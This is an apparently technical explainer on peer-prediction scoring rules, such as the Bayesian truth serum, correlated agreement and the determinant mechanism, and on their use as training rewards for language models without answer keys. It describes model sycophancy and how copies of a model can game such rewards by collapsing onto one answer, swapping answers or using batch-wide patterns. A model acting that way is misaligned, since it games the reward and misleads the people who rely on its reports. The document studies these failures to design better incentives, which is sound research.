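A model that already answers mostly honestly may stay honest even if another shared rule would score higher. Training usually makes high-scoring answers only slightly more likely at each step, and the first steps away from honesty can lower the score.

Suppose that each copy in the summary example says yes without reading with probability *e*, and is otherwise honest. Under output agreement, the chance of a match is

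0.68 − 0.36*e* + 0.68*e*².

The score falls as *e*, the rate at which a model blindly says yes, rises to about 0.26, and it regains its starting value only at about 0.53. A model that blindly says yes less than 26% of the time therefore scores better by becoming more honest. Above that level, small changes that raise the score lead towards always saying yes. Under output agreement, it makes no difference whether training rewards each copy for its own score or for the pair's total, because both copies always get the same score. The choice can matter under scoring rules that give the two copies different scores.

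People stayed honest less reliably in *Trick or Treat*. In version 2, 32% of players began honestly, and nearly all of those who later changed their rule switched to always saying gummy bears, the more common candy. Honesty was an equilibrium there too, but most of the other players did not start out honest.

The margin can also disappear when signals lie on a continuous scale. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) examines reporters who see such a signal but must answer yes or no. Reporters close to the threshold between yes and no may gain by misreporting, and if those with the most to gain switch first, the threshold slowly moves.

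Suppose, for example, that copies' impressions of how faithful a summary is follow a bell curve, and that the threshold for yes is low enough that honest copies say yes to 60% of summaries. A copy whose impression is just below the threshold expects its peer's impression to be closer to the average, and so above the threshold. Under output agreement, it therefore does better to say yes. As such copies switch, yes becomes more common, which gives copies with slightly lower impressions more reason to switch too, until every copy says yes to every summary.

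Reporters who start out honest are more likely to stay honest if the score also rewards honesty most. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of learning reporters in which honesty was much more stable when the score rewarded it more than other ways of reporting.

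## Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Output agreement pays best when everyone gives the same answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes this reward for unanimity by paying for answers that are more common than the reporters predicted. If everyone gives the same answer and everyone predicted this, nobody earns anything. The method uses the reporters' own predictions in place of a known prior.

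### How the score works

Each reporter submits an answer, along with a prediction of the share of reporters who will give each possible answer. For every answer *k*, the principal works out *s*(*k*), the share who actually gave it, and *g*(*k*), the geometric mean of the shares that reporters predicted for it. A reporter who gave answer *k* and predicted the shares *q* earns the sum of two scores:

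- information score: ln(*s*(*k*) / *g*(*k*))
- prediction score: the sum over all answers *j* of *s*(*j*) ln(*q*(*j*) / *s*(*j*))

The information score is positive if the answer was more common than predicted. The prediction score is a log score that is zero if the prediction was exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose a large group of honest reporters reads a faithful summary. Of these reporters, 80% see yes and predict that 68% will say yes, while the other 20% see no and predict that 32% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.68^0.8 × 0.32^0.2, or 0.585, and for no it is 0.372. A yes answer therefore scores ln(0.8/0.585), or +0.313, and a no answer scores ln(0.2/0.372), or −0.621. If the summary is unfaithful, the two scores swap.

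A reporter who saw yes believes that the summary is faithful with probability 0.8, and so expects these information scores:

- honest report: 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621 = +0.13
- opposite report: −0.8 × 0.621 + 0.2 × 0.313 = −0.43

Reporters expect to score higher by answering honestly because those who saw yes expect more yes answers than those who saw no. The average prediction combines both groups' expectations, so each honest reporter expects their own answer to be more common than predicted.

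The prediction score averages −0.13 whichever answer the reporter gives, because one answer barely changes the shares in a large group. An honest reporter therefore expects a total score of zero.

If everyone says yes and predicts 100% yes, the information score is ln(1/1), or zero, compared with +0.13 for honest reporters. But if everyone swaps yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, they still earn as much as honest reporters.

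### Small groups, and reports without predictions

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs a large group. How large depends on the prior, which the principal doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example where three reporters are too few. A reporter with a yes signal expects a score of −0.45 from answering honestly and +0.30 from answering no. In a very large group with the same prior, the expected scores are 0.19 for answering honestly and −0.24 for answering no.

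The robust version works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two answers. With reporters Ann, Ben and Cal, the principal scores Ann's answer by taking Ben's prediction of the share of yes answers and moving it up if Ann said yes, or down by the same amount if she said no. The step is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The principal then treats the result as a forecast of Cal's answer and scores it with a quadratic rule, under which the expected loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the forecaster's real belief.

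In the summary example, Ben predicts 0.68 or 0.32, so the step is 0.32 either way. Suppose Ann saw yes. If Ben predicts 0.68, he also saw yes, and the probability that Cal says yes, given both signals, is 0.76. Ben's prediction moves to 1.00 if Ann reports yes and to 0.36 if she reports no. If Ben predicts 0.32, the probability given both signals is 0.50, and his prediction moves to 0.64 if Ann reports yes and to 0 if she reports no. In both cases, reporting yes brings the forecast closer to the probability given both signals. Ann's expected score is 0.75 if she reports honestly and 0.61 if she lies. She also gets a quadratic score for her own prediction of Cal's answer.

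However, the robust version rewards unanimity. If all three say yes and predict 100% yes, each earns 2, the highest possible score, while honest reporters average 1.54. Witkowski and Parkes also describe a randomised form for four or more reporters that fixes the group's total payment, so no other equilibrium pays the group more than honest reporting does.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) does not ask reporters for predictions. The principal publishes the shares of all answers so far and pays a reporter only for matching a peer. The payment is inversely proportional to the published share of the answer, so a match on a rare answer pays more. If the disappointed buyer from the earlier example is in a market where 65% of past reports are good, a match on "good" pays 1/0.65, or 1.54, and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.35, or 2.86. She gives the next buyer a 46% chance of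 a bad experience, so she expects 1.33 from reporting "bad" and 0.82 from "good".

Honesty is an equilibrium here only if the published shares are close to the reporters' common prior. Seeing an answer must also raise a reporter's probability for that answer by a larger factor than for any other. With two possible answers, this second condition holds whenever seeing one answer makes it more likely that a peer saw the same one. Buyers who all switched to "bad" would earn 2.86 each at first. Once the published shares reflected the switch, each would earn only 1, less than the 1.18 that honest buyers average. But Faltings and colleagues assume that reporters don't collude and that each takes part only once, whereas a model in training answers repeatedly.

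### Copies as the respondents

Mytsyk and colleagues use the original serum to train models not to give in to users. For each true-or-false question, they sample 64 answers from one model, each with a prediction, and use the serum's scores as rewards, so training doesn't require the correct answer. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

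Their theory assumes independent draws, a shared prior and stochastic relevance. It also assumes that sycophancy affects only the answer. With a fixed probability, a copy repeats the user's view regardless of its signal, and otherwise it reports the signal.

Mytsyk and colleagues support this last assumption with transcripts in which the model reasons to one conclusion and then gives the opposite answer. The assumption wouldn't hold if the user's opinion changed the reasoning. The signal would then already be biased towards that opinion, and so would an honest report of it. They cite earlier work that found sycophancy in models' internal representations as well as in their choice of output, so this is a real possibility.

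Three theorems follow from these assumptions. The first is that a copy earns the most by predicting what it really expects the others to say, whatever answer it gives itself. This holds exactly for a group of any size when the two scores have equal weights.

The second theorem is that, in the limit of a large group, repeating the user's view gets a lower average score than honesty. In the summary example, suppose the user says the summary is faithful. If all the other copies are honest, always answering yes gets an average information score of −0.15, while honesty gets +0.13. If a quarter of the copies repeat the user's view, and every copy's predictions allow for this, the averages are −0.05 for always answering yes and +0.11 for honesty.

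The predictions have to account for copies that repeat the user's view. If a quarter of the copies do this but everyone still predicts 68% or 32%, as in an honest group, then yes is more common than predicted whether or not the summary is faithful. Always saying yes then scores +0.22 on average, while answering honestly scores +0.08. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise early in training, until the predictions adjusted. Sycophancy did rise early in four of the five runs that used the serum's scores, but each setting was run only once, so this could be noise.

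The theorem is also about averages over many questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues point out that honest copies can earn less than dishonest ones on a single question. When the summary is faithful, a copy that always says yes earns 0.31, while honest copies average 0.13. The researchers consider this the least harmful case, because most copies already agree with the user.

The third theorem covers copies that all adopt the same answering rule. In a large group, no such rule earns a higher information score than honesty, and a rule that sometimes gives the same answer for different signals earns strictly less. Output agreement failed this comparison between shared rules. In the summary example, honest copies earn 0.13, which is the maximum. Always giving the same answer earns zero, and always giving the opposite of the signal also earns 0.13.

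The third theorem's implications for training are less clear. The theorem compares one group with another, while GRPO compares answers within a group. The total reward is zero in every group, so honest copies receive no more in total than copies that always say yes. If all copies give the same answer and predict it with certainty, every reward is zero, so training no longer changes the model. Mytsyk and colleagues say they haven't proved that training lowers the rate of sycophancy.

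### Whether a model knows how often it says yes

This depends on the copies being uncertain how often their model says yes. If every copy knew that the model says yes to a certain question 70% of the time, their predictions would match the actual share, and the information score would be ln(0.7/0.7) for yes and ln(0.3/0.3) for no, both of which are zero.

In a group of 64, sampling noise would still produce small scores. If 48 copies answered yes, a yes would score +0.07 and a no −0.18. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these chance differences would change the model as much as real ones. In a draw with fewer yes answers than expected, the change would go in the opposite direction.

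Mytsyk and colleagues accept that models can partly predict their own behaviour, but argue that a model can't work out the frequencies in a single run. They also point out that each question includes a random role and goal, such as a school teacher who wants to give a factual answer, which changes how often the model says yes. The random role is not a very convincing reason for uncertainty, because the copies can see it in the prompt.

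Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would say yes to a question, and the predictions correlated strongly with the actual shares. A strong correlation across questions still leaves room for uncertainty about any one question. But the serum requires that, in response to the same prompt, copies that drew yes predict more yes answers than copies that drew no. Mytsyk and colleagues leave even the simpler comparison, between the copies' predictions and the group's actual answers, to future work.

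Training may also gradually remove the uncertainty, because the prediction score rewards copies for predicting the group's answers more accurately. As all their predictions approach the actual shares, every information score approaches zero.

Mytsyk and colleagues prompt the model for the percentage of *people* who would answer "true", and they use the reply as a stand-in for the copies' prediction of one another. Even a model that could perfectly predict its copies' answers could therefore get information scores other than zero. Suppose that 60% of copies call a common myth false, but they predict that only 30% of people would. "False" then scores ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and "true" scores −0.56. The training questions did include common myths, so the reward may have raised accuracy partly by favouring answers that the model gives more often than it predicts people would, an effect the theorems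 don't cover.

### What happened in training

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, with 800 for training and 100 for the final test. Mytsyk and colleagues asked each test question with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Training cut the share of answers that changed from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points, which was not significant.

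They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed, with a reward for correct answers, and with the serum's variants. The table gives the changes for SmolLM3-3B, in percentage points, on a test prompt that didn't ask for predictions.

| Reward | Answer flips | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
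| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Robust serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Robust serum, randomised | +0.2 | −5 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14 |

With the information score alone, the model collapsed onto one answer when given the prompt it had trained on. This can happen when, for example, 95% of copies answer yes but all of them still predict 80%. Yes then scores +0.17 and no scores −1.39, so training removes the last few no answers. The prediction score would normally prevent this by rewarding the copies for raising their predictions to 95%, where both answers score zero.

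The prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full serum. This result fits poorly with the theory, because under the second theorem the whole advantage of honesty comes from the information score. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The model read in its prompt that it would earn a reward for an answer more common than expected, and this alone may have discouraged it from agreeing with the user. Alternatively, copies that gave the majority answer may have made better predictions, in which case rewarding predictions indirectly rewarded that answer.

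The robust serum has the strongest guarantee for small groups, but it made sycophancy worse. This fits the calculation above, in which unanimous copies earn 2 and honest ones 1.54. The randomised form keeps the total reward constant, but it didn't help either. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewards reduce sycophancy if they are larger for rarer answers, as in the original serum and the peer truth serum. Their simpler explanation is that the robust serum scores each copy against only two others, so its rewards are much noisier than ones that use all 64 answers.

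The peer truth serum's success is also harder to explain than the conjecture suggests. Mytsyk and colleagues kept a separate record of past answers for each question. A copy's chance of a match is the current share of its answer, and the reward for a match is inversely proportional to that answer's past share, so the expected reward depends on the ratio of the current share to the past share. An answer that stays at 20% of copies therefore earns no more on average than one that stays at 80%, while an answer whose share is growing earns more than either.

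The effect didn't carry over well to other models. On the same questions, three of the five base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B) showed no significant reduction in flips, though Qwen3-4B had less room to improve because it initially flipped on only 10% of questions. The fifth model, Phi-3-mini, improved significantly only on the prompt that asked for predictions. It also collapsed onto one answer later in training, so Mytsyk and colleagues had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand.

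In a separate test, a simulated user pushed back over five turns. All five models held their position longer after training, by 0.18 to 1.04 turns on average, and the gain was significant for three. A model that always gave the same answer would also do well on two of the test's three parts.

Training on the serum used about eighty times as much computation as supervised training, mainly because it generates 64 answers for every question. The best supervised method, which trained the model to give the correct answer whatever opinion the user stated, reduced flips to 1%. The serum therefore makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce. All these results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and a single training run per setting.

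### Choosing the surprising answer

A principal can also use the serum's central idea to choose among answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, a rule known as "surprisingly popular".

Suppose that 80% of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but predict that 80% will say Philadelphia because it is more famous. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but its actual share is 80%, so the rule picks the correct answer, Harrisburg. According to MIT, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests with people, which included questions about state capitals, diagnoses by dermatologists and estimates of art prices.

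The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and expect most others to get it wrong. Copies of one model have no obvious equivalent, because a copy that happens to sample the right answer has the same information as one that samples a wrong answer, and may well make the same prediction about the other copies. If it does, the gap between an answer's actual and predicted frequency measures only the model's error in predicting its own answers, which may be unrelated to which answer is true.

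Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this rule and four others: majority vote, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by predicted popularity. They sampled 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models and also pooled the models' answers. The questions were all yes-or-no or true-or-false, and came from four sets covering reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. None of the five rules was consistently better than a single answer.

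For individual models on the reading comprehension questions, the surprisingly popular rule came within about 2 percentage points of a majority vote, a small difference with only 100 questions. On the forecasts, every rule performed at about the level of chance. On the expert questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, the surprising answer was usually wrong, and choosing the opposite was right 80% of the time. That set had only 35 questions, and the exam's compilers had kept questions that leading models failed, which may explain why the models' shared leanings were toward wrong answers. On the other sets, choosing the opposite did no better than chance. A principal without an answer key therefore couldn't know whether to follow the surprising answer or choose the opposite.

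Shuo Liu found similar results in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, where four language models judged 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every version of the serum tested were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Their confidence levels were more realistic, though, and the versions of the serum had a 21–32% lower calibration error.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite the failure of polling as a reason to reward surprisingly common answers instead of agreement. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested choosing the surprisingly popular answer, and found it no more reliable than polling. Both studies can be right, because they use predictions for different purposes. Training with the serum is meant to make a model report what it believes, while the surprisingly popular rule is used to judge whether that belief is true.

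Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no choice was correct. Different models still agreed more often than chance, with an agreement score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the agreement between models must therefore come from shared habits of answering instead of shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using a model's predictions of consensus to flag questions on which models may share a mistake, so that the principal can look up evidence or ask a person.

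## Scores that need no prior knowledge of the reporters

A score is detail-free if a principal can use it without knowing how the reporters' signals are distributed. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make a score detail-free. The principal can ask reporters to predict one another's answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum, or can ask many similar questions and collect only the answers.

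The second way replaces the prior with extra questions. In the summary example, the principal needed the prior to know how often two reporters would match by luck. With a stack of summaries, the principal can measure this by comparing one reporter's answer about one summary with another reporter's answer about a different summary. How often these answers match depends only on how often each reporter says yes. If reporters match 50% of the time across different summaries and 68% of the time on the same summary, the extra 18 points must come from something about the summary.

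### Bonus and penalty questions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh based a payment on this comparison for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues describe the method in three steps.

1. Two reporters, Ann and Ben, each answer several questions, at least one of which they share.
2. The principal picks a shared question at random as the bonus question, then picks two other questions as penalty questions, one that Ann answered and one that Ben answered.
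3. Both reporters earn 1 if their reports on the bonus question match. Both lose 1 if Ann's report on her penalty question matches Ben's report on his.

Honest reporters match on the bonus question with probability 0.68 and across the two penalty questions with probability 0.50, so they average 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say yes, they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both say yes at random 80% of the time, a strategy that no score based on a single question could beat, they average 0.68 − 0.68 = 0.

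Reporters must not know which questions are used for the bonus and which for the penalty. If they did, they could both say yes to the bonus question and give opposite answers to the penalty questions, earning 1 every time. The principal therefore shuffles the questions separately for each reporter and assigns the roles at random. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with this shuffling, a reporter who changes rules from one question to the next earns the same on average as one who uses a fixed mixture of those rules.

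This score also behaves better in training than output agreement. Suppose again that each copy says yes without reading with probability *e* and is otherwise honest. The average score is

0.18(1 − *e*)²,

which falls as soon as *e* rises above zero and never recovers. Under output agreement, a model that blindly said yes more than 26% of the time scored better by doing so even more often. There is no such tipping point here, but there is a dead end. If every other copy always says yes, a copy that starts reading the texts still averages zero, so the score gives a fully collapsed model no push back towards honesty.

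### The delta matrix

Shnayder and colleagues analyse these scores with a table that they call the delta matrix. For each pair of signals, it gives the probability that Ann and Ben see that pair on the same question, minus the probability that they see it on two different questions:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(Ann sees *i* and Ben sees *j*) − P(Ann sees *i*) × P(Ben sees *j*).

In the summary example, both reporters see yes on the same summary with probability 0.34 and on different summaries with probability 0.25.

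| | Ben sees yes | Ben sees no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sees yes | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| Ann sees no | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 |

The average score is the sum of the entries for which the two reports match. Honest reports match in the two positive cells, which gives 0.18. Reporters who always say yes match in all four cells, which gives zero. If Ann always says yes and Ben is honest, their reports match in the whole column where Ben says yes, which also gives zero because every row and column sums to zero. If both reporters swap their answers, they match in the same cells as honest reporters and also score 0.18. No pair of rules can score higher, because 0.18 already includes both positive entries and neither negative one.

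### When near misses count as agreement

With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can backfire. Suppose reporters grade essays as weak, fair or strong, with this delta matrix:

| | Weak | Fair | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Fair | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Strong | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

Honest graders average 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.22. But when one grader finds an essay weak, a peer is also more likely than usual to find it fair, and the score does not count this correlation. If both graders call every fair essay weak, their average also includes the two entries of 0.02 and rises to 0.26.

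Correlated agreement, proposed by Shnayder and colleagues, removes this temptation. Its scoring table has a 1 for each pair of reports whose entry in the delta matrix is positive and a 0 for every other pair, so "weak" from one grader and "fair" from the other now count as agreement. Honest graders average 0.26, and they gain nothing by calling fair essays weak.

The proof of informed truthfulness has two steps. First, the average score for honest reports is the sum of all the positive entries in the matrix. Any other pair of fixed reporting rules also scores 1 for some pairs of signals and 0 for the rest, so its average score is the sum of the entries for the pairs that score 1, which can't exceed the sum of the positive entries. A random rule averages over fixed rules, so it can't do better either. Second, if Ann ignores her signal and always gives the same report, whether a pair of signals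 scores 1 depends only on what Ben saw, so each column of the matrix is either included in full or left out. Every column sums to zero, so the average score is zero.

Calling fair essays weak still pays as much as honesty, because "weak" and "fair" have the same pattern of signs in the matrix. The guarantee is therefore informed truthfulness, not strong truthfulness. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common such patterns are in 325,523 peer grades from an online course platform, covering 104 grading questions. Paying for exact matches was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. In about half of the 104 questions, no two grades shared a pattern, so merging grades would have lowered the graders' pay under correlated agreement. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that for some distributions no scoring table achieves strong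 truthfulness, even if the principal knows every entry of the matrix.

### Learning the table from the reports

Correlated agreement requires the signs of the matrix but not the sizes of its entries. A principal who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. In each half, count how often each pair of reports occurs on the same question, and subtract the rate that the reporters' overall frequencies would produce by chance.
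3. Score each half with the signs from the other half.

No report affects the table used to score it, but reporters could still distort the tables by misreporting on all the questions, though they would gain little. Even if they could choose any table of zeros and ones along with their rules, the most they could score is the sum of the true matrix's positive entries, which honest reporters get when the learned table is right. The remaining risk is that the learned table is wrong by chance. The number of questions needed to keep the possible gain from dishonesty below ε with probability 1 − δ grows in proportion to *n*³ log(1/δ)/ε², where *n* is the number of possible answers. Halving ε takes four times as many questions, and going from two possible answers to five takes about sixteen times as many.

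*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of learned tables. If Ann swaps her answers while Ben is honest, a table learned from their reports will treat disagreement as agreement, and Ann will earn as much as if she had been honest. The paper studies federated learning, where several parties train one model on private data and share only their updates to it. Each of the model's parameters becomes a yes-or-no question about whether its value should go up. In one test with a learned table, a party that reversed all its updates damaged the model and still received full pay.

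Witt and colleagues drop the table and return to paying for exact matches, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did. Under this rule, Ann in the summary example would average 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 by swapping alone. Paying for exact matches is safe only if each signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. This condition holds for yes-or-no questions with positively correlated signals but fails for the essay grades. When Witt and colleagues applied the score to fine-tuning language models in four subject areas, honest updates scored highest, parties that contributed nothing scored about zero, and parties that reversed their updates scored clearly below zero. However, the parameters of one model are hardly independent questions, so the theory applies only loosely to these tests.

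If everyone swaps, paying for matches doesn't distinguish swapping from honesty either. Witt and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that most parties are honest. That assumption gives little protection when the reporters are copies of one model, because a shared rule makes either all of them swap or none of them.

### Paying for information

The mutual-information framework of Kong and Schoenebeck (journal version 2019) explains why these scores work and how to find others. Shannon's mutual information, used earlier to compare independence conditions, is one possible measure of the dependence between two reports. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) state two requirements for such a measure in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. It must be zero when the reports are independent, and it must never rise when either reporter garbles a signal, that is, replaces it with something computed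 from it, possibly with added randomness. If a principal pays each reporter the value of such a measure for their reports, honesty is best for each of them whatever rule the other follows.

Correlated agreement fits this pattern. With the right table, honest reporters' average score is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the delta matrix. In the summary example, this is half of 4 × 0.09, or 0.18. Garbling merges cells of the matrix or spreads them over other cells. Positive and negative entries that land in the same cell cancel, so the sum can shrink but not grow.

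Shannon's measure is harder to use as a payment, because no payment based on a fixed number of questions equals it on average. Calculating it directly from the observed reports pays reporters for random answers. Suppose two reporters toss coins to answer two questions. With probability 1/4, both give one yes and one no, and their reports look perfectly related, with a mutual information of 0.693. Their average score is therefore 0.17, though the true value is zero.

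### The determinant mechanism

In 2020 Yuqing Kong found a measure that a principal can pay out exactly. It starts from the table of probabilities for each pair of reports on the same question:

| | Ben reports yes | Ben reports no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports yes | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Ann reports no | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The determinant of this table is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. It would be zero if the reports were independent. The measure is the square of the determinant, here 0.0081.

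Suppose Ann reports yes with probability *a* after seeing yes and with probability *b* after seeing no. Her rule multiplies the determinant by *a* − *b*. This factor is 1 if she is honest, −1 if she swaps the answers, 0 if she always says yes, and 1 − *e* if she says yes regardless of what she saw with probability *e* and is otherwise honest. The factor always lies between −1 and 1, so no rule raises the square of the determinant above its honest value. The same holds for more than two answers, since any reporting rule still multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1.

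Ben's rule multiplies the determinant by a factor that Ann can't change. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for Ann, meaning that no other rule pays her more, whatever Ben does. Swapping pays her the same as honesty, and if Ben's reports carry no information, every rule pays her zero.

The principal asks four yes-or-no questions, divided into two pairs. For each pair, it counts how often each combination of reports occurred and takes the determinant of the 2×2 table of counts. The result is 1 if both reporters changed their answer between the two questions and agreed on both, −1 if both changed and disagreed on both, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two results. Honest reporters average 0.18 on each pair and so 0.0324 on the product, which is four times the squared determinant of the joint probabilities of their reports.

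Honest reporters in the summary example receive a payment of 0 in 92% of batches, 1 in 5.6%, and −1 in 2.4%. Aznag and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over every way of dividing the questions into pairs. They also rescale the measure to have a maximum of 1, which makes its value under honest reporting 0.13. For four questions, their method simplifies to a short list of payments.

| Reports on the four questions | Payment | Chance if honest | Chance if tossing coins |
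|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes twice and both no twice, or opposite answers twice each way | 8/3 | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Each of the four combinations once | −4/3 | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Anything else | 0 | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The gains and losses of coin-tossers cancel exactly. In this example, the new payments have 44% less variance than the original ones on the same scale, but they are still noisy. It would take about 170 batches, or 680 questions, for the average payment to honest reporters to be two standard errors above zero. With the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, 58 scores from at most 174 questions are enough.

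### How many questions it takes

Aznag and colleagues prove that no useful measure of this kind can equal the average payment with three questions or fewer. The probability of any particular sequence of reports is a product of one probability per question, so the average payment over *k* questions is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in those probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, a polynomial that is zero for all independent reports must have the determinant as a factor. The measure also can't be negative, because garbling a report never raises it and garbling a report into pure noise brings it to zero. It therefore can't change sign where the determinant does, so the determinant must appear as a factor twice. This makes the degree at least four, which requires at least four questions.

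With four or five yes-or-no questions, the squared determinant is the only possible measure, apart from rescaling. From six questions on, there are others.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score needs only three questions because it assumes that a yes from Ann makes a yes from Ben more likely. If it made a yes from Ben less likely, the score would penalize honest reports. Squaring the determinant makes the direction of the relationship irrelevant, but it requires a second pair of questions.

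*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to *n* possible answers, where 2*n* questions are necessary and sufficient, so a five-star rating takes ten questions. If the two reporters choose from answer sets of different sizes, such as stars for one and yes or no for the other, no fixed number of questions is enough to reward the reporter with the larger set.

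More possible answers also make the determinant's payments very small. For the essay grades, the determinant is 0.0014, and honest graders would receive about 0.00007 on average over six questions, even though most nonzero payments are 1 or −1. The determinant's advantage over correlated agreement is that it falls to zero when graders call every fair essay weak, a strategy that correlated agreement paid as much as honesty. But the determinant is also zero if honest graders never use one of the available grades, and Kong proves that every measure with a fixed number of questions shares this defect.

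Kong also offers a weaker score that needs only four questions, regardless of the number of answers. Its average is the sum of the squared entries of the delta matrix. The score deters random answering, relabelling and mixtures of the two, but not merging answers. For example, if only one grader calls fair essays weak, the average rises from 0.040 to 0.052.

Varying the number of questions also avoids the limit. Aznag and colleagues describe a score that uses three questions on average and penalises every loss of information, even with many possible answers. The questions stop after two unless each reporter repeats their first answer on the second. If both do, the questions continue until the reporter being paid gives that answer again, and the payment is larger the longer this takes. A reporter who notices this can collect more by holding back the repeated answer.

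### Rules that look across questions

These guarantees assume that a reporter applies the same rule to each question separately. But a student with a pile of essays, or a model with a batch of questions in its prompt, can look at all of them before answering any. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines whether the determinant mechanism still works in that case.

Honest reporting maximizes Ann's average payment if the peers treat each question separately. The determinant for a pair of yes-or-no questions is zero if Ann gives the same report on both. If she gives different reports, its average is the difference between Ben's chances of saying yes to the two questions, given what Ann saw. This difference is zero when her two signals are the same, so she can affect her average payment only when they differ, by reporting them as they are or reversing them. Since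 the payment is the product of two determinants, she does best by being honest in both pairs or reversing both.

The guarantee fails if the peers also follow rules that span the batch. If two copies both answer yes, no, yes, no without reading anything, each pair has a determinant of 1 and the copies earn 1 every time, about 31 times the honest average in the summary example. Copies that get the same batch in the same order could easily produce such a pattern.

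Shuffling the questions separately for each copy solves this problem. A copy that answers by position is then equally likely to give its two answers in a pair in either order, and swapping them reverses the sign of that pair's determinant, so the average payment is zero. Asking each question in a separate run is simpler, because a copy that sees only one question can't apply a rule to the batch.

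Finer signals cause a problem that shuffling can't fix. In earlier work, Frongillo, Ian Kash and Mary Monroe found that the determinant mechanism is generally not truthful when signals lie on a continuous scale but reports don't. Suppose Ann thinks two summaries are both faithful but is surer of the first. She expects Ben to call the first faithful with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.65. If she reports honestly, the determinant for that pair of summaries is zero. Calling the second summary unfaithful raises the pair's average determinant to 0.10, which raises her average score whenever the other pair's average determinant is positive.

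Separate runs would stop Ann from comparing the two summaries, but her threshold for saying yes could still move. In the earlier example, copies' impressions followed a bell curve and honest copies said yes to 60% of summaries. Under output agreement, they drifted towards saying yes to everything. Under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, yes is the better report only if the copy's impression raises the peer's chance of saying yes above the usual 60%, which a borderline impression doesn't do. If two copies' impressions have a correlation of 0.5, a copy with honest peers does best by saying yes to about 53% of summaries. As the other copies adjust in the same way, the share moves towards half. The reports stay informative, but the copies no longer apply the standard the principal asked for.

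### When the average isn't all that matters

All these results assume that reporters care only about their average payment. Zhang and colleagues give two examples where this assumption fails, workers who get a bonus above a threshold and student graders who care about their final letter grade. It could also fail in training that keeps only a model's highest-scoring answers.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer two questions, and each question serves once as the bonus and once as the penalty under correlated agreement. Ann gets the worst possible score, −1, only if she gives different answers to the two questions and Ben disagrees with her on both. In the summary example, this happens to an honest reporter 5.1% of the time. It never happens to a reporter who always says yes, so someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst score will always say yes.

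Zhang and colleagues propose scores that satisfy a stronger condition. If the peer is honest, an honest reporter must be at least as likely to reach any threshold as a reporter who follows any other rule. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

One way to achieve this is to convert the score, which lies between −1 and 1, into a chance between 0 and 100% of winning a fixed prize. An honest reporter in the summary example wins 59% of the time and one who always says yes wins 50%. Since there are only two outcomes, everyone prefers the higher chance of winning. But a single win or loss is very weak evidence about a reporter's work. Splitting the questions into *K* separate groups and holding a lottery for each makes the score √*K* times as sensitive to effort, relative to its noise.

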